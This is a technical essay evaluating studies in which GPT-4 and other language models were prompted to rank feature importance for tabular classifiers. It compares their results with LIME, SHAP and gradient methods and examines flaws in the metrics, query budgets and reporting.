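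The probabilities that the prompt leaves out would have supplied that information. For a logistic regression, they contain almost everything of value, because the log-odds of the predicted probability $p$ are exactly linear in the input:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=w\cdot x+b.$$

The Blood model has four weights and one intercept $b$, so five suitable queries give five equations that can be solved for the exact weights. The same method needs 14 queries for the Adult model, and neither case requires a language model or a sample of 10,000.

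Some real black boxes return only a class, such as "approved" or "declined". An observer then can't use the equations, but can't use the selection rule either, because classes alone don't show which copies the black box was confident about.

### Ten thousand queries for sixteen rows

Kroeger and colleagues introduced LIME-16 as the counterpart of a prompt with 16 examples, and in 2024 they described it as having the same number of perturbations. Both methods do end up using the same number of rows, but that count leaves out the queries needed to choose them.

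| Method | Black-box queries per explanation | Queries for 100 test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation prompt, most confident copies | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| SHAP | 500 | 50,000 |
| LIME-16 | 16 | 1,600 |
| Changing each feature once | 5 (Blood) to 14 (Adult) | 500 to 1,400 |

The last method queries the black box on the original input, then changes one feature at a time slightly and records how much the probability changes. This approximates the gradient using only the black box's outputs, so it would work on neural networks as well as logistic regressions. Any new method should be compared with this baseline, since it takes little compute and gradients are among the most faithful explanations in these experiments.

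These differences matter when the black box is slow. If each query took a tenth of a second and the queries ran one at a time, the perturbation prompt would require about 17 minutes of queries before the language model could start. LIME would require 100 seconds, and LIME-16 less than two seconds.

If a language model scores higher than LIME-16, we can't conclude that it makes better use of the same data, because its 16 rows were selected from 10,000 while LIME-16's are random. LIME-16 also has an advantage, since it receives probabilities and the language model receives only classes. A cleaner experiment would give both methods the same 16 rows with the same outputs. A comparison of query efficiency would instead allow each method the same number of queries, with no restriction on how they are used.

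The perturbation prompt would probably do reasonably well in that second experiment, because most of the 10,000 queries add little. The next table applies the earlier calculation to smaller pools. Its last column gives the distance from the original input to the class boundary at which the expected number of copies that cross the boundary is eight.

| Copies in the pool | Expected difference between the classes | Difference divided by chance error | Distance to the boundary |
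|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 14 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 11 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 7 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 0.16 | 3 | 0 |

Cutting the pool to 1,000, the number that LIME uses, would reduce the difference by only a fifth. It would mainly affect inputs far from the boundary, for which the smaller pool might not contain eight copies of the other class. LIME doesn't need those eight copies because it works from probabilities.

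### Black boxes that are not linear

The calculation so far has used a linear black box, for which the distance between the copies and the original makes no difference. With a neural network that distance matters, which is why LIME gives distant copies less weight. Choosing the most confident copies instead favors distant ones, since it discards the typical copies and keeps those that moved furthest in the direction that affects the prediction. In the blood donor's rows, A moved by 0.29 on average, while values in the unperturbed records that Kroeger and colleagues print range only from 0 to 1.

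Suppose feature B has no effect until it has risen by 0.2, after which it raises the predicted probability steeply. The gradient for B is zero at the original input, and B would barely affect the prediction gaps, because the noise used to compute them rarely exceeds 0.2. But B would have risen past that point in most of the copies with the highest probabilities, so the prompt would make B look like a leading feature. Whether that is wrong depends on how large a neighbourhood the explanation should cover, but treating B as a leading feature would lower the score.

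Interactions cause a different problem for anyone who reads the features one at a time. The standard example is XOR ("exclusive or"), in which neither of two features has an effect on its own and the output depends on whether they agree. In these made-up rows, the class changes when A and B move in the same direction, and C is irrelevant.

| Copy | A | B | C | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
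| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0 |

A and B each average zero both where the class changed and where it didn't. C averages 0.075 in the first two rows and −0.025 in the others. Subtracting averages therefore ranks C first, although A and B completely determine the output.

LIME misses this too. Its linear model has no term for a combination of A and B, so with many copies all three coefficients would be close to zero. SHAP can do better because it compares coalitions of features. If high and low values of A and B are equally common in the data, knowing only one of them leaves the expected output at 0.5, while knowing both makes it 0 or 1. SHAP splits that change equally between the two features.

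A language model could also, in principle, do better than LIME here. It isn't limited to linear relationships, so it might detect that A and B have matching signs whenever the class changes. The large values of A and B would help them stand out. The instruction prompt makes this less likely because it requires the model to rate A before assessing B, and A alone is uninformative. The plain perturbation prompt leaves the possibility open.

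This blind spot is narrower than the example suggests, because it is complete only when the original input sits at the point where both effects cancel. If the input lies well to one side of that point, increasing A usually moves the output in one direction, so A gets an ordinary positive or negative difference, as does B.

Building an XOR into an artificial black box would test whether a language model can find something that LIME can't. Kroeger and colleagues used models trained on real records, where nobody knew beforehand which interactions to look for. More recently, Menevse, Raza and colleagues (2027) studied a simpler case in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Local Explanations for Linear Additive Models*. In these models each feature contributes separately, so such interactions cannot occur.

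## Comparison with established explainers on tabular classifiers

Linear models can't show whether a language model would notice an interaction, but their weights are known, so researchers can check explanations against them. Half of the main experiment on tabular data relies on such checks. The experiment compared GPT-4 with LIME, SHAP, the four gradient methods and a baseline that ranks features at random. It appears in *Are Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?* (Kroeger, Ley and colleagues, 2024), a retitled version of their 2023 paper on the four prompts.

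The comparison covered four datasets: Blood, Recidivism, Adult, and Credit, which has ten features and records whether credit card customers defaulted. Two models were trained on each dataset, a logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden layers. The networks did not predict much better than the logistic regressions. On Adult, the network was right 80.1% of the time and the logistic regression 77.4%, while on Blood the network was worse, at 64.7% against 70.6%. Every method then explained the model's predictions for 100 test inputs.

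The scores cover the top one, two and three features. Kroeger and colleagues combine these scores into an area under the curve, which amounts to an average over $k=1$ to $3$.

### The scores

For the logistic regressions, each cell shows feature agreement (FA) followed by rank agreement (RA), both measured against the coefficients ranked by size. The GPT-4 column shows results for PG-ICL, the 2024 version of the instruction prompt.

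| Logistic regression | Random | SHAP | GPT-4 | LIME | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 0.502 / 0.232 | 0.723 / 0.556 | 0.875 / 0.742 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Recidivism | 0.308 / 0.127 | 0.473 / 0.217 | 0.756 / 0.275 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Credit | 0.173 / 0.095 | 0.212 / 0.161 | 0.646 / 0.594 | 0.988 / 0.985 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Adult | 0.130 / 0.053 | 0.387 / 0.150 | 0.669 / 0.622 | 0.963 / 0.953 | 0.999 / 0.999 |

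SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients score the same as the plain gradient to within 0.001, and gradient-times-input scores about the same as SHAP.

For the neural networks, each cell gives PGI (higher is better) and then PGU (lower is better).

| Neural network | Random | SHAP | GPT-4 | LIME | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 0.090 / 0.091 | 0.098 / 0.085 | 0.104 / 0.064 | 0.116 / 0.061 | 0.115 / 0.060 |
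| Recidivism | 0.092 / 0.146 | 0.122 / 0.130 | 0.146 / 0.099 | 0.149 / 0.096 | 0.149 / 0.095 |
| Credit | 0.053 / 0.176 | 0.098 / 0.150 | 0.165 / 0.084 | 0.173 / 0.071 | 0.173 / 0.072 |
| Adult | 0.064 / 0.213 | 0.075 / 0.225 | 0.208 / 0.107 | 0.229 / 0.078 | 0.228 / 0.081 |

Kroeger and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 performs on par with LIME and the gradient methods on the networks, and better than SHAP and gradient-times-input on both the networks and the logistic regressions. They don't claim that these prompts match LIME and the gradient methods on the logistic regressions, where they describe those methods as almost perfect. But they write in the abstract, without qualification, that language models perform on par with state-of-the-art explainers, which leaves out the exception shown in the first table.

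### How close "on par" is

The PGI scores on the logistic regressions suggest that GPT-4 comes closer on the networks for a reason that isn't specific to networks. The next table places GPT-4 on a scale where 0% is the random baseline's score and 100% is the gradient's.

| | FA, logistic | RA, logistic | PGI, logistic | PGI, network | PGU, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 75% | 66% | 94% | 56% | 87% |
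| Recidivism | 65% | 17% | 93% | 95% | 92% |
| Credit | 57% | 55% | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| Adult | 62% | 60% | 93% | 88% | 80% |

The first three columns give scores for the same prompt on the same black boxes. GPT-4 is almost as good as the gradient on all four by PGI, but far behind by FA. So whether GPT-4 is "on par" depends mostly on the measure.

PGI is more lenient than FA because it weights each feature by how much it moves the prediction, while FA counts every feature in the top $k$ equally. The difference is large when one feature dominates. On the Adult network, perturbing only the feature ranked highest by the gradient gives a PGI of 0.224. The average over one, two and three features is 0.228, so the second and third features add almost nothing. On Credit, the corresponding scores are 0.166 and 0.173. An explainer that finds the dominant feature in these networks will get close to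 the highest PGI even if the other features it lists are irrelevant.

Even on PGI, GPT-4 trails the gradient on Adult, the dataset with the most features, scoring 0.179 against 0.224 when only the top feature is considered. The low score on Blood probably means less, because the random baseline scores 0.090 and the gradient only 0.115, so explainers are hard to distinguish on that dataset.

The standard errors don't show whether the two explainers perform equally well, either. On the Adult network, the two PGI scores are 0.208 and 0.228, each with a standard error of 0.014, so the error bars overlap. But most of that error comes from differences among the test inputs, because some predictions are easier to change than others. If both explainers were tested on the same 100 inputs, comparing their scores input by input could give a much more precise estimate of the difference. Kroeger and colleagues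 don't report this paired comparison or say how small a difference would count as parity.

They also suggest that language models may be better suited to larger datasets. On the networks for the two larger datasets, Adult and Credit, the PGI of their prompts was on average 145% higher than that of SHAP, gradient-times-input and the random baseline, compared with 21% higher for Blood and Recidivism. But by the same calculation, the plain gradient's PGI was about 168% and 26% higher. The advantage grows because the three comparison methods do worse on the larger datasets, so any explainer that finds the dominant feature will appear to benefit.

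The claim about LIME-16 is harder to check because the tables of tabular results omit it and the evidence is a bar chart. In 2023, Kroeger and colleagues wrote that their prompts beat LIME-16 on the networks, and *Are Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?* repeats this. In the July 2024 version, they claim only that the two perform similarly. Similar performance would be a modest result, because the language model's 16 rows come from 10,000 queries.

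### The first feature and the ones after it

In the 2023 abstract, Kroeger and colleagues report that language models identify the most important feature with 72.19% accuracy, averaged over four datasets and two kinds of black box. The average can't cover both kinds, because this is an FA score, which requires a reference ranking, and only the logistic regressions have one. The results section describes the figure as an average over four datasets and three prompts, for logistic regression.

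RA falls as the list gets longer. It is 0.722 for the top feature, 0.446 for the top two and 0.376 for the top four. These figures contain more than they seem to, because RA is simply the number of correct positions divided by $k$. At $k=1$ there are 0.722 correct positions on average, and at $k=2$ there are $2\times0.446=0.892$. The difference is the rate at which GPT-4 got the second position right:

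$$0.892-0.722=0.17.$$

A random ranking would get the second position right about 15% of the time, averaged over the four datasets. Recidivism is part of the problem, because two of its features have almost equal weights and GPT-4 tended to list them in alphabetical order. Kroeger and colleagues write that the three RA scores leave Recidivism out, but the scores of 0.722, 0.446 and roughly 0.4 for $k=3$ average to about 0.5. In their main table, the mean RA is about 0.50 with Recidivism and 0.60 without it, which suggests that the three scores include it.

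The 2024 scores allow a similar check on each dataset. With PG-ICL, GPT-4 put the right feature first for 91.8% of the Credit inputs. An explainer that matched this rate but chose its other features at random would have an FA between 0.61 and 0.64, depending on how one computes the area under the curve. GPT-4 scored 0.646. On Adult, where GPT-4 put the right feature first 86.9% of the time, the same calculation gives an FA between 0.56 and 0.59, and GPT-4 scored 0.669. GPT-4 therefore identified the weaker features of the Adult model better than chance, but barely did so for the Credit model, where most of its score came from one feature. The Credit result is about what one would expect from 16 rows that show one strong feature clearly and leave the others within the chance error.

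Blood has a different problem, which is that its reference ranking (A, C, B, D) is nearly alphabetical. An explainer that ignored the data and always returned A, B, C, D would get the top feature right for every donor, with an FA between 0.75 and 0.83 and an RA of about 0.6. GPT-4 scored higher, with an FA of 0.875 and an RA of 0.742, but its advantage is much smaller than the comparison with random rankings suggests. Kroeger and colleagues could have avoided this problem by assigning the letters at random for each prompt.

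Alphabetical order can score this well on Blood because all 100 donors have the same reference ranking. A logistic regression has one set of coefficients, so the ranking doesn't change from person to person, and the same is true of the 100 people in the Adult data. FA and RA are meant to evaluate explanations of single predictions, yet here an explainer could get a perfect score while ignoring which person it was asked about. The first table also uses only four reference rankings, one for each logistic regression. Its small standard errors measure how GPT-4's answers vary between sets of perturbations, not how well it would do on a fifth logistic regression.

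The differences between the 2023 and 2024 versions of the paper give some sense of the uncertainty in GPT-4's scores. The established explainers' scores are the same in both versions, which suggests that the black boxes and test inputs did not change. Between the instruction prompt and its successor, GPT-4's FA on Adult fell from 0.748 to 0.669 and its RA on Recidivism fell from 0.478 to 0.275, while its FA on Blood rose from 0.802 to 0.875. The wording of the prompt changed between versions, and OpenAI may also have changed the model behind its API. Some of these shifts are around three times as large as expected from the printed standard errors.

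The July 2024 version of the paper names HELOC, a dataset of home equity credit lines, but the tables have no row for it. LIME's PGU of 0.221 for the top feature of the Adult logistic regression is probably a copying error. It is identical to SHAP's, even though LIME's top feature was correct 99 times out of 100 (an FA of 0.990) and SHAP's only 2 times. LIME's PGU should be almost the same as the gradient's, which is 0.073 with an FA of 1.000.

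### Why SHAP scores so badly

In both tables, SHAP is the weakest of the well-known explainers. On Adult, it ranked the feature with the largest coefficient first for only 2% of the inputs, compared with 6% for the random baseline. Since SHAP is widely used, a result below chance may mean that it measures something different from what the test measures.

For a linear model, the SHAP value $w_i(x_i-E[x_i])$ depends on how far the feature is from its average, while the reference ranking uses $|w_i|$ alone, so SHAP can rank the features in a different order.

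Suppose a lender predicts the risk of default from a borrower's debt and recent credit inquiries, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$f = 0.10 + 0.40\times\text{debt} + 0.20\times\text{inquiries}.$$

The average borrower has a debt of 0.50 and an inquiry score of 0.20, which gives a risk of 0.34. One applicant has a debt of 0.55 and an inquiry score of 0.90, and therefore a risk of 0.50.

| | Debt | Inquiries |
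|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Distance from the average | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| SHAP value | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| PGI if ranked first | 0.032 | 0.016 |

The applicant's risk is 0.16 above average, and SHAP correctly attributes 0.14 of that to the inquiries. Replacing the applicant's inquiries with the average value lowers the risk to 0.36, while replacing the debt with its average lowers it only to 0.48. Yet SHAP's FA at $k=1$ is zero, because debt has the larger coefficient.

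The coefficients are also correct, but they measure how the predicted risk changes with each feature. Raising debt by 0.1 would add 0.04 to the risk, while raising inquiries by 0.1 would add only 0.02. Applicants need the SHAP values to learn why the lender considers them riskier than other people, and the coefficients to learn which small change would move the prediction most.

The Adult data probably contain a real case of this. They include capital gains, which most people do not have. If feature D, which has the largest coefficient, is capital gains, it would explain little about how a typical person's prediction differs from the average, and SHAP would be right not to rank it first. The prediction would still be very sensitive to D, because a large gain would change it a lot.

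SHAP's scores also depend on its baseline, the values that stand in for missing features. The baseline is an optional setting in *KernelShap*, an implementation in the popular Captum library. If the baseline is all zeros, the SHAP value for a linear model is $w_ix_i$, the same as gradient-times-input. The two methods score almost the same throughout the experiment, with FAs of 0.212 and 0.211 on Credit, for example. This suggests that Kroeger and colleagues ran SHAP with a baseline at or near zero, although they don't specify one. With a baseline of zero, any feature whose value is zero gets a SHAP value of zero, however large its coefficient.

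Kroeger and colleagues switched off the final multiplication in Integrated Gradients. With it on and a baseline of zero, the method would rank a logistic regression's features exactly as gradient-times-input does, and its FA on Credit would fall from 1.000 to 0.211. This one software setting changes what the method measures, so it could move the method from the top of the table to near the bottom without making its measurements any less accurate.

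GPT-4 beats SHAP only in the narrow sense that its rankings agree more closely with the coefficients. This is no reason to replace SHAP with GPT-4 to account for the difference between a prediction and a baseline, because the experiment did not test GPT-4 on that task.

### Small noise also rewards gradients

PGI and PGU don't avoid this problem, even though they test the black box itself instead of using a reference ranking. They measure the effect of small changes to the input, and the gradient is almost by definition the right answer for small changes.

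When the noise $\delta$ is small, the change in the prediction is approximately the sum of each feature's nudge times its gradient:

$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)\approx\sum_{i\in T}\delta_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

where $T$ is the set of $k$ features that receive noise. Since the nudges are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average size of this sum is

$$\mathrm{PGI}\approx\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i\in T}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2}.$$

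Under this approximation, choosing the $k$ features with the largest absolute gradients maximizes PGI. It also minimizes PGU, because the remaining features have the smallest gradients. No explainer can beat this choice by more than the approximation error. In the lending example, with $\sigma=0.1$, ranking debt first gives a PGI of 0.032, and SHAP's choice gives half that.

The gradient serves as the reference answer in the second table as well as the first, so it is misleading to treat it as a competitor that GPT-4 has nearly matched. LIME does almost as well as the gradient because Kroeger and colleagues set it to sample with the same noise, a standard deviation of 0.1, that they used for the prompts and the prediction gaps. SHAP is the exception because it replaces features with baseline values instead of changing them slightly.

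This also limits what the neural networks add to the experiment. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs around the input, and its PGI is within 0.001 of the gradient's on all four datasets. Although the networks are nonlinear, they must be close to linear in the small region the test covers, or at least close enough that curvature does not affect which features rank highest.

The scale of the features also matters. If a feature runs from 0 to 1, a nudge of 0.1 is a tenth of its range. Suppose an income column runs from nothing to a million dollars because of a few very rich people. A tenth of that range is $100,000, an enormous change for most people in the data, while a tenth of the age range might be seven years. The black box will therefore look very sensitive to income. Measuring income on another scale would change its coefficient, gradient and place in the ranking without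 changing any prediction. SHAP values would stay the same, because rescaling changes the coefficient and the distance from the average in opposite directions.

### Which explainer to take as the reference

Krishna and colleagues call such conflicts between explainers the disagreement problem. They found that practitioners who encountered it had no principled way to decide which explanation to follow. Researchers face the same decision when they choose a reference for a benchmark. Kroeger and colleagues chose the coefficients, against which SHAP scores poorly, whereas Geng and colleagues used SHAP for their credit model in 2026. They could not use the gradient because that model used decision trees. A high score on one test would not imply a high score on the other, even if the language model reasoned equally well in both.

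There is still a good case for the measures that Kroeger and colleagues used. The coefficients of a logistic regression are among the few undisputed facts about a black box. They don't depend on what a human reader finds convincing, and a language model can't match them by writing well. PGI and PGU extend the test to models without such coefficients and depend only on the black box's behavior. These measures are therefore a useful safeguard against plausible but false explanations.

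Adding small noise also usually keeps an input closer to a realistic case than replacing its features with averages does. Replacement can produce combinations that do not exist, such as a person with an average income and no job, and the black box may behave oddly on inputs unlike any in its training data. Small noise can still produce unrealistic inputs, as the perturbed yes-or-no features in the Recidivism data show.

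It is also reasonable to judge GPT-4's answers by sensitivity to small changes, because the PG-ICL prompts give it small changes around one input and have it identify the features that drive the output. LIME, in the form used here, has the same goal, so its comparison with GPT-4 is the most informative one in the experiment. LIME does better on all four logistic regressions, with an FA of at least 0.963 against at most 0.875 for GPT-4. It uses a tenth as many queries, though it has the advantage of access to probabilities.

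A fair comparison with SHAP would need a different prompt. Its rows would show the black box's predictions when various groups of the applicant's features are set to their averages, and the language model would have to identify which features account for the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction. For a linear model, the reference ranking would then order features by $w_i(x_i-E[x_i])$. This ranking would differ between applicants, so a language model could no longer do well by giving the same list for everyone.

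## How the prompt and the choice of language model change the result

Asking the language model for what SHAP computes would change its task. Kroeger and colleagues tested smaller changes that keep the task the same. They varied how the prompt presents the rows, how many rows it contains, the surrounding text, and the language model. They ran most of these tests on only two datasets, Blood and Adult, and published the results mainly as charts, so the direction of an effect is usually clearer than its size. The newest language model they used dates from January 2024.

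### Format, wording and number of rows

The clearest improvement came from prompts that showed changes instead of perturbed values. In 2023, Kroeger and colleagues compared the two formats on the Adult logistic regression, and changes scored better on all four faithfulness measures. In 2024, they found the same on average across both datasets, for neural networks as well as logistic regressions.

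Comparing the 2023 and 2024 scores helps to separate the effect of the prompt's format from that of its guidance. In 2023, only the instruction prompt included changes, and its mean scores over four datasets were higher than the perturbation prompt's by about 9% for FA and 27% for RA. In 2024, both prompts included changes, and the reported advantages were 7% for FA and 16% for RA. Part of the earlier advantage therefore probably came from the format, although other things also changed between the two versions.

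Removing the context (the opening lines that describe the black box) made no significant difference. Those lines mostly repeat what the rows already show, such as the number of features.

The evidence on telling the language model to reason first is contradictory. Kroeger and colleagues tested removing the instruction "Think about the question" from the P-ICL prompt. On Blood, the effect had no consistent direction. On Adult, removing the phrase generally improves the scores according to the paper's text, but including it consistently improves them according to the chart's caption. The paper has no table of these scores to show which is correct. Either way, the test of reasoning would be weak if the next sentence of the prompt stayed in place, because it tells the language model to explain its reasoning before answering.

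A 2023 study also varied the language models' temperature. The scores hardly changed, but at higher temperatures the models replied more often that they did not have enough information.

The number of rows mattered more. Kroeger and colleagues tried between 4 and 64 rows (the 2024 version goes up to 32 in the main text and 64 in the appendix), and the rankings were less faithful with very few or very many. For the logistic regression on the Adult dataset, FA, RA and PGI fell at 64 rows for all four of the 2023 prompts. LIME's scores did not fall in this way as it received more samples.

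Worse data can't explain the fall. Choosing the 64 most confident copies out of 10,000, instead of the top 16, brings in slightly less extreme ones, which lowers the expected difference between the classes from 0.68 to about 0.61. But four times as many rows halve the chance error, from 0.05 to 0.025, so subtracting averages would separate the features almost twice as well as before. Kroeger and colleagues suggest that the language models struggled with longer prompts or were reluctant to analyse them, since fewer of the replies contained a usable ranking. With 13 features, 64 rows contain 832 numbers, not counting the outputs.

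### Which language model answers

On the Adult data, GPT-4's FA was 4.5% higher than GPT-3.5's, averaged over the four 2023 prompts, and its RA was 48% higher. FA ignores order, so the two models must have named mostly the same features, with GPT-4 putting more of them in the right positions.

GPT-4-0125-preview, the model from January 2024, scored higher than GPT-4 on FA, RA and PGI. Kroeger and colleagues attribute this to its more recent knowledge and reduced "laziness", meaning that it leaves tasks unfinished less often. The second reason is more convincing, because world knowledge helps little when the features are called A, B and C. They also tested two models with publicly available weights, Llama-2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which performed similarly to each other and, on average, worse than GPT-4.

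### A near tie in alphabetical order

For the logistic regression trained on the Recidivism data, GPT-4 with the P-ICL prompt ranked the right feature first for only 1.1% of defendants, well below the 13% for random rankings. The PG-ICL prompt raised GPT-4's figure to 26.9%.

Kroeger and colleagues attribute GPT-4's errors in identifying the top feature to its tendency to list nearly tied features alphabetically. GPT-4 generally placed both leading features in the top two, but the one with the slightly larger coefficient has the later letter, so alphabetical order almost always puts the wrong feature first.

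The averages from 2023 suggest that GPT-4 had otherwise done very well. Suppose a reply always names the right three features, swaps the first two and puts the third where it belongs. Its FA is then 0, 1 and 1 for the top one, two and three features, and its RA is 0, 0 and 1/3. If one computes the area under the curve with the trapezoid rule, the combined score is

$$\frac{s_1+2s_2+s_3}{4},$$

where $s_k$ is the score for the top $k$. This gives an FA of 0.750 and an RA of 0.083. The published scores for the perturbation prompt in 2023 are 0.744 and 0.084. GPT-4 therefore seems to have found the three most important features for nearly every defendant, and still scored below chance on the first one.

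Sixteen rows are too few to show which of two nearly equal weights is larger, because the gap between them is much smaller than the chance error. The same behaviour would have scored close to 100% if the two letters had been exchanged, and about 50% if they had been assigned at random. The 2023 instruction prompt scored about 50%, as a coin toss between the two features would. Its running rank may have stopped GPT-4 from falling back on alphabetical order without helping it measure which weight was larger.

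This tie also affects the evidence that guidance helps in general. If P-ICL still swapped the two features in 2024, its RA on Recidivism was about 0.09, compared with 0.275 for PG-ICL. Averaged over four datasets, that difference would account for about 0.05 of PG-ICL's advantage in mean RA. The reported advantage of 16% is about 0.08 in total, so more than half of it could come from how GPT-4 ordered two almost equally important features.

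### Replies without a usable ranking

GPT-4 sometimes gave no ranking at all, and did so much more often than the weaker GPT-3.5. These are the shares of unusable replies with P-ICL:

| Language model | Adult, logistic regression | Adult, neural network | Mean over eight black boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1% | 1% | 0.62% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 14% | 4.75% |
| GPT-4-0125-preview | 2% | 2% | 1.25% |

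With PG-ICL, whose directions end in a complete ranking, GPT-4 had no unusable replies on any dataset.

Kroeger and colleagues do not explain how these unusable replies enter the averages, but they appear to have left them out. P-ICL's rate of correct top features on the Adult logistic regression is 0.716, with a standard error of 0.050. A rate out of 100 inputs would be a whole number of hundredths, which 0.716 is not. The rate and standard error fit 58 correct answers out of 81. PG-ICL's rate of 0.869 fits 86 out of 99, and 99 minus 18 unusable replies is 81.

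Counting the 18 missing answers as wrong would lower P-ICL's rate from 72% to 59%. PG-ICL would stay at 87%, so its lead would almost double. For a lender that must give every rejected applicant a reason, 59% is the relevant figure, because the lender can't skip difficult cases. Someone who wants to know how well GPT-4 reads the rows when it answers might prefer 72%, but that could be too high. If GPT-4 refused mainly when the rows contained little information, the inputs it answered were easier than average, whereas LIME explained all 100.

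Leaving replies out also makes the other comparisons less reliable. GPT-4-0125-preview answered nearly all the Adult prompts, including some that GPT-4 had declined, so its average may include harder inputs. Similarly, if the language model answered fewer prompts at higher temperatures, its scores could stay steady even if its performance fell.

Refusals may not be the only reason some answers are missing from the results. On the Blood dataset, every reply was usable, but PG-ICL's rate of 0.845 and its standard error are consistent with 71 correct answers out of 84. Kroeger and colleagues do not explain why 16 donors would be missing.

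### Two wrong answers

GPT-4's printed replies about two blood donors described only the direction in which each feature changed. The first reply was correct, and the second put B and C in the wrong order. To test whether directions alone would lead to these answers, the next table counts the rows that fit a simple rule for each feature, such as "C falls when the class changes and rises when it doesn't". The second column covers 11 of the 16 rows and assumes the class changed wherever A rose, which agrees with GPT-4's description.

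| Feature | First donor | Second donor |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16 of 16 | 11 of 11 |
| B | 12 of 16 | 11 of 11 |
| C | 16 of 16 | 10 of 11 |
| D | 10 of 16 | 7 of 11 |

Ranking the features by these counts, with ties in alphabetical order, gives A, C, B, D for the first donor and A, B, C, D for the second, the same as GPT-4's answers. This crude method would explain both the success and the failure, but two replies are too few to establish that GPT-4 works this way.

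For the second donor, subtracting averages gives differences of 0.65 for A, 0.24 for C, 0.18 for B and 0.02 for D, which matches the reference order. C leads B by only 0.06, about as much as the chance error for a single feature, so a careful reader could also have put B and C in the wrong order.

The incorrect Adult reply, a guess of D, F, G, J, K from the size of the changes, is worse. GPT-4 did raise one fair objection to the format, that a binary output doesn't show how much each feature contributed. Here are the relevant features in the 11 rows that Kroeger and colleagues print:

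| Feature | Difference between classes | Average size of change | Position in the reference ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.65 | 0.32 | 1 |
| I | 0.15 | 0.12 | 3 |
| A | 0.15 | 0.12 | 6 |
| F | 0.12 | 0.10 | 5 |
| G | 0.05 | 0.15 | 9 |
| K | 0.02 | 0.09 | 13 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.06 | 2 |
| J | 0.00 | 0.06 | 7 |

GPT-4 did not follow its own method. The five features with the largest changes are D, G, I, A and F, while J ranks eleventh of the 13 by size. K has the smallest coefficient in the model. The five letters in the answer are also in alphabetical order, so they may not be a ranking.

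Subtracting averages would have given D, I, A, F, M, which includes three of the correct top five features instead of two. It would still have missed C, the second most important feature, because these rows contain almost no trace of it.

GPT-4 wrote that the task was impossible, but this reply ends with a list, so the script could score it. It gets full marks for the top feature because D is correct. A reply with the same doubts but no guess would have counted as unusable.

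### Newer models and models that run code

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of these experiments with a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It also seems that no one has repeated the 64-row test on models that handle long prompts better, or let a model run code on the rows. Geng and colleagues used newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but gave them no perturbations. Later models may well avoid GPT-4's mistakes, but we can't determine that from their scores on general benchmarks.

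*Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) provides the nearest evidence, though it tested language models on a different task, reverse-engineering black boxes from inputs and outputs. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, did not do significantly better than models without explicit reasoning, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Letting the language model choose its own inputs and revise its hypotheses helped in almost all cases. A perturbation prompt doesn't allow this, because Kroeger and colleagues choose all the rows in advance. A language model that could query the classifier might change B and C separately and compare the results.

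Letting the language model run code would remove some of the errors described above. A few lines can subtract averages or fit a regression, as easily for 64 rows as for 16. But code wouldn't add information to the rows, so C would still be almost undetectable in that Adult prompt. To use SHAP, which GPT-4 recommended in another Adult reply, the language model would also need to send new inputs to the black box.

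*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) proposes a system of this kind, in which a language model with a code interpreter runs explanation methods when a user asks for them. Such uses seem uncommon. According to the survey *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), language models that analyze data mostly explain patterns in the data, and few explain a trained model.

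Some researchers restrict the language model to choosing among ready-made functions. In *Explainability Assistant*, Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues (2026) built such a system for a model that forecasts an office building's electricity use. When a user types a question, the language model selects from 20 functions and fills in details such as the record number. The software then computes the SHAP values. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a similar design, intended to keep the language model from generating the explanation's values.

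Krjutškov and colleagues tested whether language models chose exactly the right functions and details. In one example, a user who has just viewed record 38 types, "What is the prediction and how to change it?" The correct response calls two functions for record 38, one for the prediction and one for changes that would alter it. On two overlapping sets of 100 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 94% and 93% of the time, and GPT-5-mini was right 74% and 79% of the time.

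These percentages aren't comparable with GPT-4's feature agreement, because here the language model chooses which functions to run instead of inferring which features matter. If it chooses correctly, the ranking is as faithful as SHAP's, but a wrong choice may give the user an accurate ranking for the wrong record. An attentive user can catch that mistake because the system lists the functions it is about to run, whereas nothing in GPT-4's answer about the second blood donor would have shown a reader that B and C were in the wrong order.

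## Imitating an explainer from a few of its explanations

GPT-4 put B and C in the wrong order because it had to work out the ranking from perturbations. The explanation prompt instead gives GPT-4 four records with finished rankings to imitate. Kroeger and colleagues tried this with each of their six explainers. They concluded that four examples are enough to make a language model "mimic the behavior of any post hoc explainer".

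The scores look much better than those of the perturbation prompts. Each cell in the table gives FA and then RA, both measured against the logistic regression's coefficients.

| Logistic regression | LIME | GPT-4 imitating LIME | Gradient | GPT-4 imitating the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.978 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.997 / 0.996 |
| Recidivism | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.990 / 0.958 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.997 / 0.990 |
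| Credit | 0.977 / 0.878 | 0.954 / 0.787 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.984 / 0.896 |
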